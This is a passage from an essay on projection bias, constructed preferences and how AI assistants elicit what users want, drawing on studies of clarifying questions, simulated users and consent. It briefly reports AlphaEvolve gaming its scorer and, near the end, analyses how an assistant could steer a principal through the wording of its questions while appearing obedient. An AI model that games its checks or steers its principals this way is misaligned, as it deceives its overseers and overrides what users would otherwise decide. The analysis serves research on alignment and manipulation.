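Suppose a large meal is worth 10 to the manager when she is hungry and 4 when she is full. If *a* is 0.5 and she is hungry now, she predicts that the meal will be worth (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 10) = 7 when she is full. If a light meal would be worth 5 to her then, she orders the large one and regrets it. If she is full when she orders but will be hungry when she eats, she also predicts 7, which is 3 less than the large meal will be worth to her.

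In 1998, Read and van Leeuwen, in *Predicting Hunger*, asked people to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. As Loewenstein and colleagues describe the experiment, the participants were office workers, who chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, for delivery at one of the same two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over fruit:

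| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues treat the choices of people whose hunger would be the same at both times as their true preferences. On that reading, the figure for hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full should have dropped from 78% to 26%, but it dropped only to 42%, about 70% of the distance. Workers who were full covered 58% of the distance in the other direction. The 70% and 58% aren't estimates of *a*, because they come from counts of people, not measurements of utility. The afternoon workers may also have been more tired, not just hungrier.

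The pattern extends beyond food. In an experiment by Van Boven and others, people who owned a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, and people without one offered $1.85. Owners guessed that non-owners would offer $3.93, and non-owners guessed that owners would want $4.39. Both guesses were too close to the guessers' own figure, by nearly half the gap between $1.85 and $6.37.

People usually predict correctly which way their tastes will change, but noise may be an exception. They expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated. A manager who says she won't mind the noise from the road outside the hotel by the second day may be making an error the formula doesn't cover.

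### Coats, convertibles and snacks

Catalog orders suggest that projection bias also matters outside experiments. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) examined orders for cold-weather clothing and found that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if it was 30°F colder on the day they ordered it. This is consistent with projection bias, since someone who is freezing when she orders a coat overestimates how much she will want it later. But the effect is small for such a large difference in temperature.

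Busse, Pope and colleagues examined more than 40 million vehicle sales in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015). An earlier version of the research, summarised in NBER's *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), found that people bought more convertibles in warm or sunny weather and more four-wheel drives after a snowstorm. Lifehacker put the rise in convertible sales at 8.5%. According to *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012), a change from overcast to clear skies cut sales of black vehicles by 5.6%, and a swimming pool added $1,600 more to the price of a house sold in summer than to one sold in winter.

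A car lasts for years, so the weather on one day should hardly matter. Buyers who are swayed by it may be projecting today's tastes onto the future, but Busse and colleagues also mention present bias, which would lead people to put too much weight on driving home with the roof down, and salience, because sunshine draws attention to the roof.

Loewenstein and colleagues point out that fluctuating tastes make people more likely to buy something when they can buy it on any day but can't easily undo the purchase. They buy on a day when they overvalue it, and valuing it less later doesn't reverse the purchase. An assistant can cause the same effect by asking repeatedly. If a manager would agree to an expensive hotel on 30% of days, asking once gets a yes 30% of the time. Asking every day for up to five days and booking at the first yes gets one 83% of the time, if the days are independent (1 −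 0.7⁵).

In simple cases, most people do roughly what they said they would. Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008) describes a Dutch study in which about half the participants said they would pick fruit over a candy bar or waffle. When the snacks arrived a week later, 27% of those who had chosen fruit took an unhealthy snack instead, while over 90% of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack still took one. Overall, at least four in five participants took the kind of snack they had named. Those who gave up fruit may have mispredicted their appetite, or they may have misreported it by saying what they thought they ought to eat.

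### Treatment at the end of life

The stakes are higher for someone writing an advance directive, which sets out what medical treatment they want if they can no longer decide. They have to predict what they will want in a condition they have probably never experienced, and healthy people seem to be poor judges of such conditions. In a 1978 study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people who weren't patients rated life on permanent dialysis at 0.39, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

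Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel followed people waiting for a kidney transplant. A year later, those who had received a transplant reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who had not received one reported a higher quality of life than they had predicted. The study concerns quality of life, and a person can misjudge her future quality of life without changing her mind about treatment.

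Most treatment choices stay the same when researchers ask again. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found 24 studies of how stable people's end-of-life preferences were over time. In 17 of them, more than 70% of the preferences were stable. Choices were generally steadier among seriously ill people than among older people without a serious illness. They also tended to be steadier among people who had already done some advance planning. Decisions to refuse treatment were steadier than decisions to accept it.

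Even 70% agreement means that up to three in ten choices changed, and the earlier answer could determine whether a patient lives. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. On a yes-or-no question, Converse's calculation about voters would give 70% agreement if only 40% of people had fixed views and the rest answered at random each time. Nobody has shown that patients answer this way, but the possibility is a reason not to treat 70% as the share who hold a settled preference.

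Some changes are temporary. Peter Ditto and colleagues reported in 2006 that older people wanted less life-sustaining treatment just after a stay in hospital than they had before it. Several months later, their wishes were close to what they had been before the stay. Someone who signed an advance directive in the week she came home might have recorded a temporary preference.

Stability is also limited as evidence because people can make the same mistake twice. In most such interviews, they are imagining a future illness on both occasions, and they may underestimate life with a disability each time. Patients who can no longer make decisions can't tell researchers whether their earlier choices were right. However, Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in people's health and changes in their preferences, which is some evidence against a strong effect of projection.

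### Which self should prevail?

Loewenstein and colleagues treat the utility a person has when the time comes as the true one, so they count any gap between it and her earlier prediction as an error in the prediction. This makes sense for the manager who ordered a large lunch because she thought she would enjoy it, and who would agree afterwards that she was wrong. It makes less sense for someone who correctly predicts what she will want later and disapproves of it.

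The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student had described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She painted much the same picture every day and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin supposed that years before, when fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then catches pneumonia, should doctors treat her?

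Dworkin thought they should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which depend on a person's convictions about what makes her life as a whole go well. Margo can no longer form such convictions, so in his view the ones she formed earlier still determine what is good for her.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in 1995 that people who write these documents often know little about the condition they fear, and can't reconsider once they have it. She thought doctors should attend to the woman in front of them, who is enjoying her life. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not just want them, long after they have lost the ability to plan. If so, a patient's present wishes may also express critical interests.

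Dresser's point about ignorance is a strong objection to a directive based on a bad forecast, and the dialysis figures suggest that such forecasts are common. It doesn't apply to someone who expects to be content and still doesn't want to live that way. More evidence about how happy Margo will be can't settle whose judgement should count. Whether her earlier answer has authority over others is a separate question.

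### Experiences that change what one wants

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot predict at all how some choices will turn out for them. She imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that life is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like. Her real-life examples include having a first child. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences.

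In standard decision theory, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul objects that someone who has never had a child can't assign a value to having one, because she doesn't know what it will be like for her. If having a child will also change her preferences, it is unclear whether she should use her current preferences or the ones she would acquire.

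One reply is that she could rely on other people's experience. If 70% of parents like her found the outcome worth 8 and 30% found it worth 2, she could use the average, 6.2, without knowing what parenthood feels like. This is a reasonable way to handle her ignorance, but the parents, like the vampires, gave their ratings after their preferences had changed. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a poor reason for acting. A teenager who has a baby will probably love the child and be glad it exists, yet she may still have had better reason to wait.

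Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. If her present self values parenthood at 3 and her future self would value it at 9, weighting those two selves equally gives 6. Loewenstein and colleagues' formula mixes present and future utilities in the same way, but it describes a mistake people make in predicting what they will want. In Pettigrew's proposal, the person may know exactly what she will want and has to decide how much it should count now. He doesn't think one set of weights is correct for everyone.

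Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover what the new life, and the new preferences, would be like, rather than which life will be better. If the manager were deciding whether to have a child and an assistant asked "Would you be happier?", she couldn't predict the answer. She might be able to say whether she wants to find out what life as a parent would be like.

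## Do users of AI assistants know what they want before they see a result?

A manager asks her AI assistant to write her team a friendly invitation to a meeting. The draft comes back full of exclamation marks, and she says, "No, not like that." She may have had a tone in mind all along and described it badly, or she may have had no view about exclamation marks until she saw them. She would say the same thing in either case, but the assistant's developers have to decide which case to prepare for. If she already knew what tone she wanted, the assistant should have asked about it before writing. If she didn't, she would have given a vague answer, and the draft was a better way to find out.

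### Training models to ask for what is missing

Most research on clarifying questions assumes that the user has a complete intention which the assistant can't see. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to work such as Craig Boutilier's in 2002, which treated learning someone's preferences as a series of decisions about which questions were worth asking. Language models later made it possible to ask about almost anything in ordinary sentences. In 2022, Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues had a model judge whether a request was ambiguous and ask about it only if it was. In 2025, Shirley Wu and colleagues trained a model called CollabLLM by simulating how a conversation would continue after each reply and rewarding the replies that led to better results.

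Pranav M R and colleagues value a question by how much its answer should improve the outcome:

value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of acting now

Suppose the assistant thinks the manager is equally likely to want the team to stay overnight or go home, and that the right choice is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4. The expected value is 7 if it guesses and 10 if it asks, so asking adds 3. If it were already 90% sure, guessing would have an expected value of 9.4 and asking would add only 0.6, which may not justify interrupting her.

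This calculation assumes that one choice was right for her before the assistant asked. If her answer depends on how the question is worded, the assistant will book whatever she says and count it as a 10, even though she would have chosen the opposite had the question been worded differently.

In training, the researchers avoided this problem by fixing the right answer in advance. They took long descriptions of photographs, broke each into separate details, hid up to 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A second language model played the user, with access to the full description, but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. Training raised that share from 28% to 78% when the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail and the simulated user answered them all. Without questions,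 the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

They then tested the assistant on 76 people in 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wished. The trained assistant produced images slightly closer to the photographs than the untrained version did, and participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9. The trained assistant's questions and the answers to them were longer, but the rounds took an average of 440 seconds instead of 534.

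Participants could look at the photograph at any time, but left out details they could supply when asked. This is good evidence that people omit things they could easily report. It is much weaker evidence about people who have nothing to look up, such as the manager with a meeting next month. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people who delegate a task may often have uncertain or changing preferences.

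Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, used a similar method for everyday requests. They removed information from complete requests that people had made to a commercial AI assistant. A request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications might become "Help me work on this article". A simulated user had the full request and revealed a missing detail only when the model asked about it.

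The seven tested models usually answered without asking questions. Even on the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked a question only 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. The researchers then tried to make another model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more. When instructed to do so, it asked about complete requests almost as often as about vague ones. Training worked much better, using rewards for the details each question immediately revealed and for how complete the final answer was likely to be.

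| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked on the vaguest requests | Asked on complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instructed to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask | 91.2% | 5.2% |

These figures describe replies to test requests, so they don't show how often assistants ask questions in daily use, or whether users answer them, ignore them or find them annoying. The simulated user also cooperates fully and wants the same thing throughout. Zhang and colleagues note that a real shopper's preferences may emerge or change during the conversation.

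### A simulated user who doesn't know yet

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training AI assistants to work with users who haven't yet worked out what they want. It describes someone who asks for a personal essay and then for "a unique tone", but can't say which tone. This user finds a very emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant, and realizes only after several attempts that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

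The researchers again have a language model play the user, but they give it a tree of intents that runs from general to specific. For example, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which branches into "a cat" and "indoors". They build each tree by working backwards from a finished story, article or drawing. A language model lists the specific requirements the work meets, makes them vaguer in stages, and arranges the results into branches. Each simulated user has about 27 intents on average.

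At the start of a conversation, the user has discovered only a few general intents. The central rule is that they can state only what they have discovered. A user who has discovered only "a pet" can't request a cat or answer "What type of pet?" They can only say that something isn't right, or perhaps suggest trying another pet.

After each reply, a language model checks whether the assistant has named or shown something at the next level of the tree. If so, the user discovers that intent immediately. A related but wrong option, such as a dog for someone who will want a cat, adds 0.25 toward a threshold set randomly between 0 and 1 for each intent. When the total exceeds the threshold, the intent moves one step, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. The user can hint at an emerging intent but can't state it.

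The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered intent. In the main version of the training, it loses a thousandth of a point for every token (a word or piece of a word) beyond the first 250, up to a maximum of one point. Here is how that would work for a user who has discovered "a pet" but neither "a cat" nor "indoors":

| Assistant's reply | Length | Effect on the user | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
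| "What type of pet would you like?" | 8 tokens | None, because they can't answer | 0 |
| A story about a dog in a park | 450 tokens | Both intents come closer to discovery | −0.2 |
| A story about a cat on a kitchen windowsill | 450 tokens | They discover "a cat" and "indoors" | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 |

In the clarifying-question studies, the intention was hidden only from the assistant. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, it is hidden from the user too, but it still exists before the conversation begins. The simulated user can only discover features of the same finished story, however the assistant leads the discussion. Kim and colleagues say that they model discovery, not construction, so the assistant can bring out what users are already disposed to want but can't lead them to want anything new. These dispositions resemble Simonson's inherent preferences. Because the researchers built them into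 the simulation, it can't show whether real users construct their wants instead.

### Why asking lowered the score

Kim and colleagues scored models by the share of intents that simulated users discovered in five turns, excluding intents that every model uncovered or that none did. When they instructed Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, to help users discover their intents, its score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer. The same instruction raised the creative writing score of another small model, Qwen3-8B, from 35.2% to 39.0%, because Qwen offered concrete options. With both training and the instruction, Llama reached 51.6% on drawing but did no better than the unchanged model on technical writing.

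The researchers gave the simulated users a rule that stopped them from answering such questions, so Llama's lower score is no evidence that people can't answer them. The trained assistant still did best when two other language models played the user, but those users followed the same rule.

The trained Llama was also tested on simulated users from the CollabLLM research, whose goals are fully formed but unstated. Its task was to produce a document that matched the one the user had in mind. It scored 0.274 on a measure of overlap, compared with 0.239 for the unchanged model and 0.214 for CollabLLM. A model that learns to offer drafts and options may therefore do well whether or not its users already know what they want, so we can't infer from its success which kind of simulated user is more like a real one.

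### What 75 writers did

Kim and colleagues also recruited 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B. Among those who used the version trained with DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the unchanged model and 72% for the model instructed to support discovery.

If each group had 25 people, these percentages would represent 21, 20 and 18 of them, and the trained model's lead over the unchanged one would be one person. Even the largest gap, 12 percentage points, would have a 95% uncertainty range from about −11 to +35 points. The trained model also did better on other measures, including satisfaction with the finished writing, but the ratings of the interaction are weak evidence that people prefer one version over another.

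Some participants said the trained model seemed to anticipate what they were thinking. The model may have brought out something they already wanted. But people can also adopt a suggestion and feel they had wanted it all along, much as the man in the choice blindness experiment praised earrings on a woman he hadn't picked.

The simulation assumes that users never reverse an intent they have discovered. To check this, the researchers looked for reversals in the 75 conversations and found genuine ones in four. In one of these, a person who had asked for free verse later wanted the poem to rhyme. A language model flagged likely cases and people checked only those, so the count omits any reversals the model missed.

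Users may also change their minds without telling the assistant. For *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used language models heavily at work. One was scared to request changes to a result that was 90% right, in case the model spoiled the rest. Seven said they edited the output by hand instead of asking for a revision. A person who does this may want something quite different from what they first asked for, but the conversation won't record it.

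Even a perfect count would be weak evidence about whether the writers had their wants before the conversation. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes on average. Someone who had always been inclined towards rhyme would probably stick with it for that long, and so would someone who took it up because the model suggested it. The count supports only the narrower claim that people seldom openly contradict their earlier requests during one short writing task.

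A better test would be to show rhyming samples to some writers and free verse to others, at random. If people have latent wants, those shown the kind they don't want should tend to stay dissatisfied. If they construct their wants from what they see, each group should tend to settle on the kind of poem it was shown.

### Three kinds of missing detail

Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and classified what each design assumes about details that the user leaves out. Their three categories fit the manager's meeting well:

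| Category | What the design assumes | Example from the meeting | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Any reasonable choice will do | Which of two identical rooms to book | Choose one and let the user change it |
| Underexpressed | The user has an answer but hasn't conveyed it | Step-free access | Suggest an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct |
| Indeterminate | The user has no answer yet but isn't indifferent | Whether to stay overnight | Offer possibilities or ask exploratory questions |

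Ram and colleagues point out that similar questions can serve different purposes. "Is there anything about access I should know?" helps the manager report a decision she has already made, while "What would make the evening worthwhile?" may help her reach one. An assistant that confuses the two could mistake her first thought about the evening for a firm requirement.

Many of the systems in the review involve underconstrained or indeterminate details, which seems to conflict with the claim that most clarifying-question systems look for a hidden intention. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. The review covers open-ended creative work, such as writing and design, where designers expect people to explore. Researchers who train models to ask questions need a right answer to score the models against, so they have a reason to assume that one exists. Even in the creative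 systems, Ram and colleagues found that designers usually focused on turning an intended outcome into instructions and paid less attention to whether the user had settled on one. This finding is based on a classification of designers' assumptions and doesn't measure what users had in mind.

Ram and colleagues write that when a system offers candidates for the user to choose from, a different set "would have produced a different intent". On this view, the options help construct the intent, and experiments on decoys and defaults make this plausible. But their review didn't compare users who saw different candidates, so it doesn't test the claim. They also warn of "induced" intents, where people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea.

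Almost none of the systems distinguished a tentative preference from a commitment. If the manager said "maybe the farmhouse", such an assistant would treat it as "book the farmhouse" and could book a place she was still considering.

### Changing the standard while marking

Observations of people judging AI outputs give more direct evidence that seeing results changes what they ask for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine professionals who used language models in their work. Participants used a tool that helped them write criteria for good outputs and turn these into automatic checks. They also marked a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool selected the checks that best matched their marks.

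The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but marking the outputs helped them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People who marked some outputs before writing any criteria still refined the criteria as they marked more, and went back to change earlier marks.

The study was small, and the researchers supplied the task. But the changed marks show that participants rejected some of their own earlier judgements, as well as adding requirements for future outputs. They may have invented new standards, or an output may have reminded them of standards they already held, as the master list seems to have done for the business students. Either way, a developer who treated the first marks as final would be relying on some judgements that the participants later rejected.

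*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people are also responding partly to peculiarities of the outputs they happen to see. In that research, some kinds of criteria became less common after people reviewed outputs, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. Seeing a result can therefore make people overlook some considerations even as it brings others to mind. If the assistant shows the manager three invitations that differ mainly in punctuation, she may form firm preferences about punctuation and not notice that all three omit the address.

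### Goals that develop over months

People may revise their goals much more when a project lasts for months. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a system from the researchers' employer, Google DeepMind, that repeatedly modifies a program to find better solutions to a problem. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months. The researchers use "intentmaking" to mean discovering and refining a goal by interacting with an AI system. They contrast this with using ordinary coding agents, where they think the user's intent is "largely known" and the difficulty is communicating it.

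Some of what they call intentmaking changes the means but not the goal. One of their examples is the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Experts at the company found that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked it to improve a time-limited search than when they asked directly for the best arrangement. A mathematician who rewrites the task this way has filled in part of her plan, but she still wants the same arrangement.

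Other revisions rule out results that nobody ever wanted. AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score without making progress, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring program mishandled. A mathematician who then adds a rule against this resembles the speaker in Wittgenstein's example, who could fairly say he hadn't meant gambling with dice. The trick conflicts with what she intended even if she hadn't thought of it beforehand.

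A mathematician forms a new goal if an unexpected result leads her to pursue a question she hadn't set out to answer. In all these cases, she gives AlphaEvolve a new instruction, so the researchers would need to know why she gave it to tell whether her intention has changed.

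## Does an intention formed in answer to an AI's question carry the principal's authority?

The assistant asks the manager whether the team should stay overnight. She thinks for a few seconds and says yes, so the assistant has an instruction to book a hotel. If she had no intention until then, the instruction's authority can't come from an earlier decision, but it may come from the one she has just made. Her answer might count for less if the assistant's choice of question determined it, or its weight might depend on how the assistant obtained it.

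### Deciding instead of reporting

Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge provides the best argument that the principal's answer is fully her own. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran 2004) distinguishes theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. Someone who has walked into the kitchen and forgotten why asks a theoretical question, "What is it that I was about to do?", and has to discover an intention she already had. If she then asks "What am I going to do now?", her question is deliberative, and she answers it by deciding.

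People answering a deliberative question mostly think about the world, not about themselves. A woman who wonders whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky. Moran calls this transparency and accepts that it can fail. The same woman may conclude from her behaviour that she distrusts her brother, although she sees no reason to. But when she can answer by weighing reasons, she takes responsibility for the attitude. Moran thinks this gives her answer an authority that nobody else's description of her mind could have.

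On this account, the manager does nothing wrong if she makes up her mind only when the assistant asks, because she is answering as a decider, who is supposed to produce an answer, and not as a witness, who would fail by inventing one. The experiments on constructed preferences therefore discredit her reports of her earlier intentions, but not her authority to decide. That authority covers only what she intends from now on, so the assistant is still wrong if it tells the team that she had wanted a hotel all along.

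The legal scholar Claire Hill (2008) defends constructed preferences on similar lines in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*. She argues that people often lack a complete and stable ranking of what they want, and that this is rational. But she considers it a mistake to favour a treatment that cures 80% of patients over one that fails to cure 20%, since the two are the same.

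Moran explains how the manager's answer can settle what she intends, but not when someone else has the right to act on it. A woman who hands her purse to a robber has decided to do so, and for a good reason, but the robber still has no right to it. So the argument from Moran also needs the premise that the manager decided under good enough conditions.

The manager may also have reason to doubt her own answer. Moran's *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* takes up a challenge from two of his critics, Heal and Reginster, who asked what is supposed to be wrong with viewing oneself as a spectator would. The manager does this if she thinks "I only said yes because it mentioned the evening together". It would be an evasion to use that thought to disown a decision she still stands by. But she can also use it to decide again, and then she is exercising the authority Moran describes.

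### When reasons run out

Sometimes the manager has no reason to prefer either answer. In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser said that people choose when their preferences determine what they take and pick when they are indifferent, as Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*. For example, a shopper picks when she takes one of a dozen identical cans of soup.

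*The Concept of Picking* argues that an agent who picks falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons, so picking needs a different kind of justification from choosing. Suppose the hotel has two identical meeting rooms and the manager says "the first one" because the assistant listed it first. The order of the list determined her answer but didn't override any reason of hers. She has full authority to pick the room, whatever caused her to pick that one.

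The overnight stay is different, because she has good reasons on both sides. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that two options can be comparable although neither is better and they aren't equally good. Her example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, but the same argument works for venues:

1. The farmhouse is neither better nor worse than the hotel.
2. The farmhouse with free breakfast is better than the farmhouse without it.
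3. The farmhouse with free breakfast is still not better than the hotel.

If the farmhouse and the hotel had been equally good, the free breakfast would have made the farmhouse better than the hotel. It didn't, so they weren't equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par".

Chang thinks that people can settle these choices by an act of will. Facts about the options, such as the length of the journey, give the manager reasons whether she likes it or not. When those reasons leave the options on a par, she can commit herself to a feature of one option, such as an evening together, and so create a new reason to choose it. Chang compares this to committing oneself to a loved one or a cause. If Chang is right, the manager's answer can make it true that she has most reason to stay, rather than just reveal which option was better for her.

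Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that in many hard choices it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang replies that it would then be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which fails to explain why such choices are hard. *Incommensurability and Agency* similarly points out that when several houses seem impossible to rank, house hunters keep agonizing instead of rolling a die. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may believe one house is better and still be trying to work out which.

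Treating a hard choice as a pick can also be expensive. If the assistant's questions lead the manager to switch from the farmhouse to the hotel and then pay a fee to switch back, she loses money, much as people did when they traded bets they had priced inconsistently. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that people who systematically choose at random between options they can't compare can lose money this way, while people who deliberately select one option can avoid it. A person who is indifferent between the options loses nothing by choosing at random.

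So Chang's argument supports the manager's authority only if the manager has committed herself. In a 2024 commentary, summarized in her *Selected Publications*, Chang says that hard choices are distinctively difficult because we have to put ourselves behind an alternative. A "yes, fine" typed between two meetings may not amount to that. An assistant that mentions only the pleasant evening can also make a hard choice look easy, so that the manager never notices there was anything to commit herself to.

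### When the question fixed the answer

A magician who forces a card decides which card the spectator takes, though she feels free to take any. In the same way, if the assistant knows that one question will lead the manager to choose the hotel and another a room in town, it decides where the team will sleep when it decides what to ask. On this view, the manager's answer carries little authority of its own.

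The assistant doesn't take the decision away from the manager merely by predicting her answer. A friend who knows she loves Thai food can suggest a Thai restaurant, confident that she'll agree, and still leave the decision to her. She would have agreed however the friend had put it. The overnight stay is more troubling because she would have said no to a different but equally fair question.

Medical ethicists have argued about a similar problem, since a surgeon has to choose how to describe the risks. Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, considers people whose choices change between equally informative descriptions. A patient might consent to an operation with a 90% survival rate but refuse one with a 10% death rate. Hanna argues that a tendency to reverse one's choice like this invalidates the consent the patient gives. Luke Gelinas replied in *Frames, Choice-Reversal,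 and Consent* (2015) that the tendency alone doesn't invalidate it, and *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* also rejects the general claim.

Hanna's critics seem to be right about consent. The manager would have accepted a free castle, but that didn't mean she intended to take her team to one. Similarly, the fact that the patient would have refused shouldn't cancel the patient's actual consent. But valid consent may show only that the surgeon didn't wrong the patient. Intent alignment is supposed to give principals what they want, and an assistant could have the manager's permission to book the hotel without having learned much about what she wants.

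A middle position treats framing like ignorance. Ignorance can invalidate consent, but doctors respond by informing patients rather than giving up on consent. Similarly, the surgeon can state both the survival rate and the death rate. This works well when two descriptions give the same information. The assistant's questions about the evening and the cost raise different reasons, so it would have to mention both, and the manager might still be swayed by whichever came first.

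The debate about framing mostly concerns the patient's state of mind, while theories of manipulation also consider what the other person is doing. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulators themselves consider ideal. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that online manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Both accounts fit a salesman better than a language model that asks about the lake because similar questions earned high ratings in training. Michael Klenk's 2022 account is easier to apply to AI. He argues that influence can be manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see their reasons. An assistant that selects questions only by how often people say yes would meet that description, even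 if it has nothing like a plan to deceive.

The manager's options can shape her wants even when nobody manipulates her. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because the fox's taste has adjusted, without his noticing, to what he can get. Elster distinguished them from preferences formed by deliberate character planning, in which someone knowingly learns to want what is possible, and from preferences that people learn by experience. A learned preference should survive when the options expand, but the fox may well want the grapes again once he can reach them.

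If an assistant lists only hotels, the manager could form an adaptive preference and come to think that going home at night was never practical. The assistant can apply Elster's distinction by adding a day venue to the list and seeing whether she still wants the hotel. If she loses interest in it, her earlier preference depended on the assistant's omission. If she still wants it, she isn't just making the best of what the assistant offered, though she might not have wanted it without the first list.

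### Authority that comes in degrees

These arguments leave room for answers that carry some authority but not full authority. Several features of the conversation could make a difference:

| Feature | Why it supports the answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The manager knows what the assistant left out and who profits | She may not read a long disclosure |
| Survival under other phrasings | She gives the same answer to another fair question | She may repeat herself to seem consistent |
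| Later endorsement | She still approves after seeing the result | The result may have changed her standards |
| Ease of reversal | She can correct the decision | She may leave a booking alone out of inertia |
| The asker's stake | Nobody gains by steering her | An assistant with no stake can still steer her by accident |

Ease of reversal lowers the authority an assistant needs before acting. A free cancellation policy reduces the harm if the manager's "yes" was a poor answer, though unlike the other factors, it doesn't make that answer more thoughtful or independent. In Chang's example, a person who is fairly sure she turned off the kitchen lights can reasonably keep walking to work, but she would need to be much surer that she hadn't left her baby in a parked car. Likewise, although an assistant either books a hotel or doesn't, the authority it needs before booking can vary with the stakes.

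Agency law, which covers people who act for others, already has rules of this kind. If an agent does something without authority, the principal can ratify it afterwards and become bound as if she had authorized it. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), ratification doesn't bind a principal who didn't know the material facts and didn't realize she was missing them. If she knows she is missing something and ratifies anyway, she may be bound. A manager who dismisses the assistant's explanation of the prices takes a similar risk.

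Material facts would normally include the price of a hotel or a commission that the assistant's developer receives. The effect of a question's wording is less clearly a material fact. But the *Restatement* also requires agents who want a principal's consent to a conflict of interest to act in good faith, disclose what would reasonably affect her judgement, and deal fairly with her. If an assistant profits from the hotel and knows which question will lead her to book it, it would hardly be dealing fairly by disclosing the commission and then asking that question.

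Courts also restrict leading questions, which suggest the answer the lawyer wants. Under the United States Federal Rules of Evidence, lawyers generally shouldn't ask their own witnesses such questions, but may ordinarily use them in cross-examination. A friendly witness is more likely to accept a suggestion than a hostile witness is. A manager answering a helpful assistant is more like the friendly witness, so the assistant has reason to be careful how it words its questions.

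Leading questions are an imperfect comparison because they distort testimony about past events. The law on undue influence is closer to the manager's case because it concerns decisions. Courts may set aside a will if someone the deceased trusted overpowered her judgement, and they are more suspicious if that person helped prepare the will and benefits from it. Her signature doesn't establish that the decision was her own, even if she understood every word of the will.

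### Obeying every answer and selecting the result

In the earlier venue example, the manager favoured venue A when the assistant asked which she would rather book, and venue B when it asked what she would pay. An assistant that has learned this can get the result that suits it by choosing which question to ask, and then book the venue she favours. An auditor who compared each booking with her answer would find that the assistant had always done what she said.

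The weight she gives to travel varies between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on which of the two questions the assistant asks. The assistant can therefore select the result only if her preference switches from one venue to the other at a weight in that range, as it does here, at 0.44. If venue B scored 5 for facilities instead of 8, her preference would switch at 0.17. She would then prefer A whichever question the assistant asked, so the assistant could predict her answer but not select it.

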